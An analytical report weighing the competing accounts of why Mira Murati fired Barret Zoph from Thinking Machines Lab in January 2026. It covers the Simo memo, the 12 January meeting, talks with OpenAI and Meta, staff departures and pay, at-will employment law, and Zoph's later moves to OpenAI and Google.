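Simo wrote in the memo that Zoph told Murati on Monday he was "considering leaving" and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that staff might have seen information "from sources" that the firing was for "unethical reasons", and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." Kahn and Goldman quote these lines from Bloomberg News. Alex Heath of Sources saw the memo himself and describes it the same way.

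There is therefore little doubt about what Simo wrote. The company's side has no comparable public record, because reports of the all-hands depend on what people remembered or chose to pass on. But the memo is good evidence only of what Simo told her staff. No report places her at the 12 January meeting. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were all about to work for her, and she probably heard about the meeting from one of them. If that was Zoph, her memo and his later statement should count as one source.

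The memo shows that OpenAI was already saying on 14 January that Murati had fired Zoph after he raised the possibility of leaving. He therefore did not invent this account a week later in response to the Journal's questions about his private life. But Simo mentions the ethical accusation in the memo, so she knew about it and had reason to choose a version of Monday's events that made it look like an afterthought.

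No outlet reports that Murati has denied hearing on Monday that Zoph might leave, but The Independent's summary of the meeting doesn't mention him telling her. He could have told her in that meeting or in a separate conversation that day.

### How settled was his departure?

Simo wrote in the memo that Zoph was "considering leaving", which means he might still have stayed, while Zoph says the company learned he "would be leaving". In a public post quoted by Bloomberg, Simo also wrote that the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks", which sounds further along than either description. The Information's newsletter takes this to mean weeks of talks with all three men. That is a natural reading, but Simo could also have been referring to planning inside OpenAI before anyone had accepted an offer.

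The best-supported part of Zoph's account is that OpenAI was preparing to hire him before he lost his job. When Simo announced the hirings, OpenAI had already decided who the three men would report to. Kahn and Goldman point out that it was the head of its product efforts, not Mark Chen, its head of research. Companies usually need more than an afternoon to settle such things for three senior hires.

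But "considering leaving" looks less candid the further along Zoph's plan was. If he had all but agreed to go, either he understated his plans to Murati on Monday or Simo softened what he had said. The milder wording helps OpenAI, because firing someone for considering another job seems harsher than firing someone who has taken one.

Zoph may also have had an offer that he had not yet accepted. He and his colleagues reportedly asked on Monday for him to have more power at Thinking Machines Lab. That request makes more sense if he was willing to stay on better terms than if he had firmly decided to leave weeks earlier, although he could have asked knowing that Murati would refuse. If he was willing to stay, "considering leaving" was accurate on Monday, and "would be leaving" describes either a decision he made in the next two days or how he saw the matter afterwards.

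Zoph also does not say how the company "learned" that he would leave. He may mean his own remark on Monday, or Murati may have heard something more definite from someone else before Wednesday. She probably did not know that OpenAI was about to hire all three men, since The Decoder reports that the resignations of Metz and Schoenholz caught her off guard.

### The talks with OpenAI and Meta

*Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* reports that Zoph began talking to Altman about a return in October 2025. That would be 11 to 15 weeks before the firing, which is a long time to call "several weeks". The two timelines could both be right. Zoph and Altman may have talked in general terms in the autumn, and OpenAI may have started to work out jobs for him and the other two in December. Simo also had a reason to choose the vaguer and shorter period, since spending months recruiting a rival's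 chief technology officer would look worse for OpenAI.

Zoph may have spoken to Meta as well as OpenAI. Siegler mentions reports of such talks, but the dates and terms of any talks are not public. Heath reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached Murati earlier in 2025 about buying the startup, though the discussions did not get far. If Zoph did talk to Meta, he was looking for a new job rather than just listening to OpenAI, his former employer.

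Zoph had ordinary financial reasons to look for another job. Kahn and Goldman explain that young AI companies struggle to match larger ones' cash pay, and that shares in the young companies may eventually be worth a great deal but are riskier. OpenAI had talked about possibly going public within a year or two, which would let its employees sell their shares much sooner.

The October date supports Zoph's account because it shows that his plan to leave was real. If he had first mentioned leaving in the 12 January meeting, he might have been bluffing to get more power, or he and OpenAI might have exaggerated the plan later to make the firing look vindictive. Months of talks make both less likely.

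The same date also supports Murati's complaint, reported by The Information, that Zoph had been speaking with competitors. During the talks, Zoph was in charge of the company's technology and presumably still had access to its research plans while he discussed a job with one of its largest rivals. Even if he passed nothing on, he would take what he knew with him.

The talks also overlapped with the company's attempt to raise more money. Investors would be paying largely for its people, and Zoph was among the most senior. Murati could fairly feel that he had let her pitch investors on a team he might soon leave. It is not known whether he took part in those pitches or whether anyone asked him about his plans.

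Zoph could argue that he had good reason to keep the talks secret, since by Simo's account he told Murati on a Monday that he might leave and was fired by that Wednesday. But a chief executive can lose trust in a deputy over something legal. Proof that the talks began in October would therefore not show which side is right, because Zoph and Murati could agree on the dates and still disagree about whether he had behaved badly.

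### What OpenAI meant by not sharing the concerns

"We do not share these concerns" could mean that OpenAI had looked into the accusation and found it untrue, that it knew the facts and did not think them serious, or simply that Simo trusted Zoph. In the lines that Kahn and Goldman and Heath report, she does not say which, and she does not deny any particular act.

Robison's post and the memo both date from 14 January, so OpenAI had at most a few hours to examine an accusation that surfaced that day. It might have checked Zoph's conduct earlier, while preparing to hire him, but Simo mentions no such check. OpenAI knew him from the two years he had worked there. That experience could support a good opinion of his character, but Simo could not learn from it what had happened at another company in 2025.

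OpenAI also needed to defend the hire. Simo was giving Zoph a senior post with two people under him, and some of the memo's readers might later work for him. If she had written that OpenAI was still examining the accusation, she would have undermined him before he started. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had also seen a chance to hurt Thinking Machines Lab's fundraising by taking well-known staff. This is one person's speculation about her motives, but if it is correct, the story that Murati had fired a valued colleague for thinking of leaving helped OpenAI both to defend the hire and to hurt the lab's fundraising.

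Zoph left OpenAI again on 19 June, after five months. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no public reason. The article treats the earlier allegations as background, not as a proven cause of his exit. His departure doesn't settle whether Simo's confidence was justified, nor does it show that OpenAI had come to agree with Murati.

Two months later Google hired him. In a statement carried by IT之家, a Google spokesperson welcomed his expertise in post-training and in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The article attributes his January departure to a disagreement with Murati. Google hired him after the accusations had become public, which suggests that it did not consider them disqualifying. But large AI companies were competing hard for such researchers, and Google may have cared more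 about his skill than about what had happened at the startup.

### Did the news that he might leave cause the firing?

Zoph's "only after" is probably right about the order of events, but it is harder to infer a motive from it. The two days between Monday and Wednesday make a connection plausible, but Murati also heard the request for more power that Monday, so it was just as close to the firing.

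If Zoph's plan to leave was the main cause, Murati may have fired him as a precaution rather than out of spite. A company that learns its chief technology officer may join a rival has practical reasons to remove him quickly, even if it does not believe he has done anything wrong. It can cut off his access to code and research plans, stop him from recruiting colleagues at work, and choose a successor before the news gets out. Zoph does not use the word "retaliation" in his quoted remarks, which are consistent with either motive. But caution would not explain why Murati reportedly told staff that Zoph's conduct was to blame.

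Tulloch, another co-founder, also left for a much larger competitor, and no outlet has reported that Murati fired him when she found out. This suggests that she did not fire people simply for planning to leave, and that something else about Zoph mattered, whether his conduct, his work, his seniority or how he was leaving. The comparison is weak, though, because the reports do not describe how Tulloch gave notice or how long he stayed afterwards.

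The date Murati first offered Chintala the job of chief technology officer would be better evidence. If she offered it before 12 January, she was already planning to replace Zoph when he told her he might leave, and his explanation would be much weaker. An offer on the Tuesday would fit his account, but Murati might also have made it then because she had finally lost patience with him in Monday's meeting.

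## The account of a struggle over control and direction

Some reports describe the firing as the end of an argument over who ran Thinking Machines Lab and what it should build. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had reportedly become unhappy with the company's direction and wanted Zoph to have more say in it.

### The January 12 meeting

Two reports describe the meeting. One is the Wall Street Journal's investigation, as summarised by The Independent. The other is *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, which appears on an Indian company-registration website. The second is weaker evidence because that copy doesn't identify the author, the newspaper it came from or the people interviewed.

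According to the two reports taken together, Schoenholz asked Murati to join a meeting, and she sat down with him, Zoph and Metz. The three men argued that Zoph should have more decision-making power. Murati asked in response why Zoph had not been doing his job in recent months.

| Detail | The Independent, from the Journal | *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the meeting | Not mentioned | Schoenholz |
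| Who met Murati | Zoph and two unnamed others | Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz |
| What the men asked for | More decision-making power for Zoph | Not mentioned, though they had earlier urged her to strike a deal |
| Murati's reply | Why had he not been doing his job? | Not mentioned |
| Two days later | Murati fired Zoph | Murati fired Zoph |
| Background to the firing | His relationship and his productivity | The company's troubles and his talks with Altman |

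The reports don't contradict each other, and the Journal's two unnamed people were almost certainly Metz and Schoenholz. It is less certain that the men raised slow products or a sale on that Monday, because *Twist and turns* describes their unhappiness as background to the meeting and does not report what anyone said there.

Only four people were in the room, so the Journal's version must have come from one of them or from somebody they told. The source is hard to guess because parts of the account favor each side. Murati's question makes Zoph look as if he was asking for a promotion he had not earned, but the report also shows two respected colleagues, Metz and Schoenholz, backing him. Both then took jobs under him at OpenAI, so their support was probably sincere.

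"More decision-making power" could mean control of the research plan, a say in hiring or a share of Murati's own authority. Zoph had reportedly returned to a smaller role in July, so he may have wanted his former powers back. Neither report mentions the men asking Murati to step down. If they wanted only to restore his old role, "power struggle" overstates the dispute.

In her reply, Murati gave a reason for refusing Zoph more power but did not address whether the company was heading in the wrong direction. She may have done so elsewhere in the conversation, since The Independent reports only one request and one response.

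### Slow products and an unclear plan

According to *Twist and turns*, the three men had become "deeply unhappy" in less than a year, while the company fell behind OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products. Alex Heath reported a more specific complaint in Sources. Thinking Machines Lab had only Tinker to sell and had not been training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which a company can build products), while Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all improved their models notably during 2025.

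This complaint is awkward for Zoph because, as chief technology officer, he would normally share the blame if the technology was late. He could answer that he lost the authority to address it when his role shrank. He and Murati may therefore have been arguing about the same problem on the Monday, with Zoph wanting the power to fix it and Murati believing he was one of its causes.

Heath's sources also say that the company had struggled for a couple of months to find investors at the $50 billion valuation it wanted. This may not be a separate grievance, since investors may have hesitated because the company had so little to sell. Or they may have liked the company but thought the price was too high.

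Sources disagree about whether the company had a clear plan by January. People close to the company told Heath that it lacked a clear product or business strategy. A day later, Kahn and Goldman quoted their former OpenAI researcher as saying there had been "some frustrations about the lack of clarity" over products, but that these "have been resolved more recently". Heath's sources sound closer to the company, though "close to" could describe an investor or an employee.

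Both could be right if Murati had recently settled on a plan that some people disliked. Confusion would then have given way to disagreement, and those who had wanted something else would have had more reason to leave. Nobody has reported that this happened, but The Decoder wrote in January that the company planned to release a consumer voice assistant and its own models later in the year.

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), Murati described the "interaction models" she was trying to build. These models take in sound, text and video continuously, in 200-millisecond slices, and respond at the same time, so a person can interrupt them or talk over them. She contrasted this with building systems that work largely on their own, which she called "quite a fast way of advancing AI". Some of the delay that frustrated the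 three men may therefore have come from her choice of a slower approach. But no report mentions that they objected to interaction models, and she may have described the approach differently in January.

Kahn and Goldman suggest that the three men's move to the product side of OpenAI may mean they hoped to do more applied work than Thinking Machines Lab had allowed, but OpenAI could have placed them there for its own reasons. Zoph's next move also suggests a return to research. According to *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he said in August that he would concentrate on reinforcement learning and post-training at Google DeepMind.

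The complaint about slow products continued after the three men who reportedly made it had left. In May, Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026) judged that the company had little to show for its money after almost 15 months. By then the company had demonstrated an interaction model, and it released Inkling in July. The three men therefore had grounds in January for calling the company slow, but they were wrong if they thought it would never release a model.

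### The talks about a sale

*Twist and turns* reports that the men had urged Murati to "strike a deal". It also reports that Meta had discussed buying the company and that Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but that nothing came of either. It does not specify which company the men preferred, or whether they wanted a sale, an investment or a partnership.

The talks with Meta took place in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was trying to rebuild Meta's work on AI. *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence*, an article first published in The Verge, reports that he discussed buying all three startups and that none of the talks led to a formal offer. The article gives reasons for the three companies together, including disagreements over price and strategy, so it is unclear whether Murati rejected the idea of selling or just the price.

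A summary on daily.dev, *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders*, instead refers to a reported $1 billion offer that was turned down. This is hard to believe, because investors put $2 billion in cash into Thinking Machines Lab that summer, and a $1 billion bid for the whole company would have been less than the cash it held.

A sale would have affected the people in the January meeting differently. Murati would have had to answer to a new owner. In the interview with Chang, she said that having her own company was a chance to "orient the entire company around that conviction", meaning her view of how people should develop AI. Employees with shares might have received cash or Meta stock that they could sell. A researcher could therefore favour a sale because the startup lacked the computing power to compete, because the payout would be large, or both. This makes it difficult to separate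 a dispute about strategy from one about money.

The Meta talks were also months old by January. If the men still wanted a deal, they were asking Murati to revisit one with Meta or find another partner, and she had no reported offer at the time.

### The resignations

Metz and Schoenholz announced their resignations in separate Slack posts during the all-hands, according to the one person who described it to The Information. Resigning during the chief executive's announcement looks like a protest, but they may also have wanted their colleagues to hear the news from them, since OpenAI was about to make their move public.

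The firing probably affected when Metz and Schoenholz resigned more than whether they did. Simo wrote, in a post quoted by Bloomberg, that all three hirings had been in preparation for "several weeks". If Metz and Schoenholz had been discussing jobs at OpenAI since December, they were already considering leaving before Murati fired Zoph. That would support the reports of wider discontent, and it would make their resignations poor evidence of what they thought of the accusations against him.

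The Decoder counts five departures that week, including the two on the Thursday, and says four of the five people went to OpenAI. *Twist and turns* reports that another nine or so of the roughly 100 employees had either joined OpenAI or received offers from it. Including the first three, that makes about 12 people, or one in eight. But an offer from OpenAI doesn't show that the recipient was unhappy at Thinking Machines Lab.

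Heath compares the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned as chief executive. Support for Zoph appears limited by comparison. No report describes a petition or mass demand for his return, and most of the staff stayed.

### Money as the simpler explanation

The former OpenAI researcher who attributed the departures mainly to money was speaking generally, not about Metz and Schoenholz. But later reporting supports the general point.

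Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) found that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left by May. Seven had gone to Meta, one to xAI and five to OpenAI, including Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Most of those who left therefore went somewhere other than OpenAI, and at least one of them, Tulloch, had left months before the January meeting.

Four people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that a major cause of the departures was pay, along with the "one-year cliff", a common arrangement in which startup employees receive no shares until they have worked there for 12 months. They then receive the first portion at once and the rest monthly, which makes the first anniversary a convenient time to leave. According to one person who left, some offers to founding members were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A recruiter said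 he used "$1.5 million cash" as a subject line to get replies from ordinary employees. Thinking Machines itself advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers.

The vesting cliff may not explain the January resignations. Murati announced the company in February 2025, and anyone who started that month would have given up all their shares by leaving in mid-January. But she already had a team by then, so Metz and Schoenholz may have started earlier. Founders also sometimes have different vesting terms.

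Kahn and Goldman also suggest that young AI companies may struggle to buy enough chips for their research, because the biggest customers get priority. A researcher who mainly wants to run large experiments could leave for that reason without any quarrel with Murati.

If the Journal's report of the request at the Monday meeting is right, the men cared at least somewhat about how the company was run. Someone who only wanted a bigger salary would have little reason to ask his chief executive to give a colleague more authority. OpenAI's offers would then have made it easier for the men to act on their dissatisfaction, since they had somewhere to go if the chief executive refused.

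Murati played down the idea of a talent war when Chang asked her what to read into the exits. According to a summary of the interview, she attributed the volatility to the speed of progress in AI. The company kept hiring and had more than 150 employees by May, but it also kept losing senior people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had announced her departure in late July, which meant that four of the six founders had left or were leaving.

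### Motives on both sides

If there was a dispute over control, Murati had a reason to remove Zoph that she might not have wanted to give her staff, since poor performance would sound better than a challenge to her. Zoph would also have had a reason to leave the dispute out of his account, because being fired for leaving attracts more sympathy than being fired after asking for more power and being refused.

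But people with a motive to make a complaint are sometimes right. Murati could have welcomed the chance to remove a challenger whose work really was poor, and Zoph could have wanted more power and also been correct that the company was drifting. To find out, one would need to know what he did in the autumn and what he told her about the relationship, and the argument over strategy doesn't help establish either.

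Metz and Schoenholz joined Zoph in Monday's request, and Schoenholz had called the meeting, but Murati fired only Zoph. She was reportedly caught off guard when the other two resigned, so she seems to have expected them to stay. Taking part in the challenge was therefore not enough to get someone fired. She may have singled out Zoph because he would have gained the extra power, and hoped the others would settle down once he was gone. Or she may have had a complaint about him that did not apply to them.

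## Where the accounts conflict and where they can all be true

Many of the claims about Zoph's firing are about different things, so the accounts contradict each other less than the coverage suggests. Some are about what he did in 2025, some are about what Murati told people on the day of the firing, and others are about why she fired him.

Only Zoph and Simo have made their claims under their own names, and they are on the same side. The other claims come from anonymous sources, such as the person who described the all-hands to Woo and Palazzolo for *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, or from articles that name no source, such as Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on the edge*. Since readers can't know an anonymous source's motives, the "interest" column describes how each claim could benefit the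 people it helps.

| Claim | Who made it | First-hand? | Interest | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati fired Zoph for "unethical conduct" | Anonymous: Robison's two sources and one in The Information | Unclear; they may only have heard what Murati told staff | Shows investors and staff that the company had good cause | Zoph says the company never gave him this reason; Simo says OpenAI does not share the concerns |
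| He was not doing his job | Anonymous: sources of Woo and Palazzolo and of the Journal | Unclear | The same | Zoph points to his projects and his leave |
| He at first denied a relationship with a junior colleague | Anonymous: the Journal's sources | Few people could have known directly | Casts doubt on his honesty | The Independent prints none |
| He shared confidential information with competitors | Anonymous: one Wired source, relayed by Gairola | Unknown | Justifies the firing and embarrasses a rival | None on whether he did it |
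| The company fired him only after learning he would leave | Named: Zoph | Yes on what it told him, no on Murati's motive | Protects his reputation | None from Murati |
| He told Murati on Monday that he was "considering leaving" | Named: Simo, in a memo seen by Sources | Probably not | Defends OpenAI's hire | No reported denial |
| He had talked to Altman since October | No source given: Infinity Compliance | Unknown | Makes him look disloyal | Simo's public post mentions only "several weeks" |
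| He and two colleagues sought more power for him | Anonymous: the Journal's sources | From one of four people, or someone they told | Could help either side | Murati reportedly asked why he had not been doing his job |

Most pairs of these claims are compatible:

| Pair of claims | Can both be true? |
|---|---|
| Murati gave the staff reasons; she gave Zoph none | Yes |
| His work was poor; he was planning to leave | Yes, and either could have led to the other |
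| He spoke with competitors; he revealed no secrets | Yes, if they discussed only a job |
| On Monday he asked for more power; the same day he said he might leave | Yes, and he may have hoped that the second would help with the first |
| On Monday he was only considering leaving; he had already resigned by then | No |
| Murati had firmly decided to fire him before 12 January; his plan to leave made her decide | No, though his plan could still have affected the date |
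| His conduct was the main cause; his plan to leave was the main cause | No, though both could have contributed |

Even Zoph's phrase "false and defamatory" doesn't contradict any claim in the first table, because no outlet appears to have reported that the company gave him those reasons.

### What Zoph heard and what the staff heard

Zoph's statement is the only public evidence of what the company told him when it fired him. There is more evidence of what it told the staff, and if the internal statement the Journal described was written, many of them may still have a copy.

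A quotation published in August may come from that statement. Drecksler (2026), in *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research*, a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, writes that Murati told staff Zoph had "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues". The item names no source, so the exact wording is uncertain, but "performance" and "conduct" match what The Independent relays from the Journal. The word "history" would mean that Murati was describing problems that went back some time, which fits the reported trouble of the summer and autumn better than a leak she had discovered that week. "Trust" could refer to the relationship that he reportedly denied, or to his talks with Altman.

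Murati may have given Zoph only one reason, that she no longer trusted him, without mentioning his performance or accusing him of unethical conduct. His denial and the reports of what she told the staff would then both be accurate. This is conjecture, but people often keep such conversations short and vague.

### What Murati knew by Wednesday

The source who told Woo and Palazzolo about a complaint against Zoph also gave some support to Zoph's account. That person said Murati told the all-hands that Zoph had been speaking with competitors. If so, she already knew or believed on Wednesday that he was in contact with them. Simo, writing from OpenAI's side, said in her memo that Zoph told Murati on Monday that he might leave. The two reports probably have separate origins, and together they make it likely that Murati had some idea of his plans when she fired him.

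How much she knew is less clear. Infinity Compliance describes Zoph as talking to Altman "behind her back", so she apparently did not know about the talks in the autumn. The article does not say when she found out or who told her.

In Drecksler's version of Zoph's account, which goes further than any other, Murati fired him only after he had "given notice" that he was leaving for another job. This may be a loose paraphrase, since neither Zoph nor Simo is quoted as mentioning a formal resignation. The difference matters because if Zoph had already resigned, the firing changed only the date and label of his exit, but if he was still undecided, it ended a job he might have kept.

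Most likely, she knew that Zoph was talking to at least one rival and might leave, but did not expect Metz and Schoenholz to go with him. The Decoder reports that their resignations surprised her.

### Had she already decided?

The Journal's sources say Murati had worried about Zoph's productivity for months. That makes it plausible that she had thought about firing him, but many managers are unhappy with a deputy for a long time and never act.

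Several details suggest that Murati had no firm plan to fire Zoph before 12 January. Schoenholz asked for the meeting, so Murati did not arrange it to dismiss anyone. During it she reportedly asked Zoph why he had not been doing his job, and his answer would have mattered less if she had already decided to fire him. A chief executive who planned to remove her chief technology officer while raising money would also normally warn the largest investors, but the announcement reportedly surprised several of them.

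None of this is strong evidence. Murati's question may have been rhetorical, and she may have kept a plan from investors for fear that it would leak. She had a successor ready within two days, which could suggest some preparation, but Chintala already worked at the company, and a small company can promote someone quickly. She had probably considered firing Zoph but not decided to. A draft dismissal letter or a message to the company's lawyers from before that Monday would show that she had already decided.

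### Did the events of 2025 cause the firing?

The trouble over the relationship in the summer of 2025 could have led to the firing indirectly. Zoph's reported denial may have led Murati to judge his work and his talks about other jobs more harshly than she would have judged another founder's. She is unlikely to have fired him simply to punish him six months later.

The events of the summer might instead have affected Zoph more than Murati, by leading him to look for other jobs, as in the version Siegler mentions. If Murati then fired him purely because he was leaving, Zoph's account of her motive would be right, but without those events he might still have been working there.

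The reporting doesn't establish whether Murati would have kept Zoph if he had never talked to OpenAI, or whether she would have fired a co-founder she trusted for considering another job. Without knowing both, we can't separate these versions. The events of the summer probably contributed to the firing, but it is hard to believe they were enough on their own, since something also had to change in January.

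### Why the company did not need a reason

Under section 2922 of the California Labor Code, a job with no specified term is at-will, meaning either the employer or the employee may end it "on notice to the other". The employer doesn't need a good reason to dismiss an at-will employee and generally doesn't have to give one.

A contract can provide more protection than section 2922 does, and an employer may not fire someone for an unlawful reason, such as race or reporting a crime. But section 2922 itself doesn't stop a company from firing an employee who is thinking of going elsewhere. In employment law, "retaliation" usually means punishing someone for something the law protects, such as complaining about discrimination. Zoph's account could therefore be completely true even if the company broke no law.

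Zoph's statement that the company gave him no reason, even if accurate, is weak evidence about whether Thinking Machines Lab had complaints against him. A company could choose to say nothing whether it had many complaints on file or none, because a former employee can dispute any reason it gives.

His contract could change this. Some founders are owed severance pay or extra shares if the company dismisses them without "cause", as their contracts define it. If Zoph had such a contract and the company wanted to avoid paying, it would probably have had to tell him what he had done wrong, so its silence would count in his favour. No outlet has reported the terms of his employment.

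### Reason, trigger and later justification

People who ask why Murati fired Zoph may want to know her reason for wanting him gone or the trigger that made her act that week. A later justification is an explanation that someone gives after the decision. It played no part in the decision, but it can still be true.

Suppose a landlord has a tenant who pays late every month. She puts up with it for a year, then ends the tenancy the week he demands a new kitchen. The late rent is her reason and the demand is the trigger. If she finds while clearing the flat that he kept a dog against the rules, and tells the neighbours that this is why he had to go, the dog is a later justification. His claim that she ended the tenancy only after he asked for the kitchen and her claim that he was a bad tenant can both be true.

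Something similar could have happened with Zoph. Murati may have been unhappy with him since the summer but kept him because losing another co-founder would have alarmed investors. Once he said on Monday that he might leave, she would have had much less reason to keep him, since she might soon lose him anyway. She could have had real complaints, acted on them only because he might leave, and not told him why she was firing him.

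His request for more power could have been the trigger instead, or the two together. Poor performance was a reason for the firing if it had already made Murati want to replace him, but a later justification if she thought of it only when she had to explain herself to the staff. Her reported worries in the months before make the first more likely. It's harder to tell which the confidentiality claim was, because nobody has reported when the company first suspected a leak. If that was after Wednesday's decision, a leak can't have been the reason for it, even if one happened.

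### Zoph's moves to OpenAI and Google

Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI confirmed his exit, and he posted a goodbye on the company's Slack, according to Field's Verge report, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. He did not immediately respond to her request for comment. He announced his move to Google DeepMind on 26 August, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat's (2026) Reuters report, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

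Reuters gives Zoph's previous post as vice president of research at OpenAI, but that seems to be his title from his first stint there. Field calls him the head of enterprise AI sales, and Drecksler says he sold Codex, OpenAI's coding tools, to businesses. According to WinBuzzer, his role reportedly involved contracts, pricing and customer support. He was best known for research, so he may have disliked running sales. Simo, who had hired him and was his boss, had given up her full-time role by July. Either could explain why he left, but neither he nor OpenAI has publicly given a reason.

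Zoph's short stay at OpenAI would be a reason to suspect that Murati was right about his work if OpenAI had fired him or complained about him, but no outlet has reported that it did. Short stays are also common among senior AI researchers, and The Next Web wrote of Zoph's moves that "nobody involved is doing anything unusual for the field".

Google's decision to hire Zoph does not show that the accusations were false, because Google badly needed senior researchers. Axios reported that two left Google DeepMind in one week in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer (the design behind most large language models), went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. It is also not known whether Google asked Murati about Zoph.

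Neither move came with new evidence about the January firing. As of early December 2026, Murati, Zoph and the company do not appear to have added anything on the record about why he was fired. In August, The Next Web found no comment from Zoph beyond the announcement of his new job.
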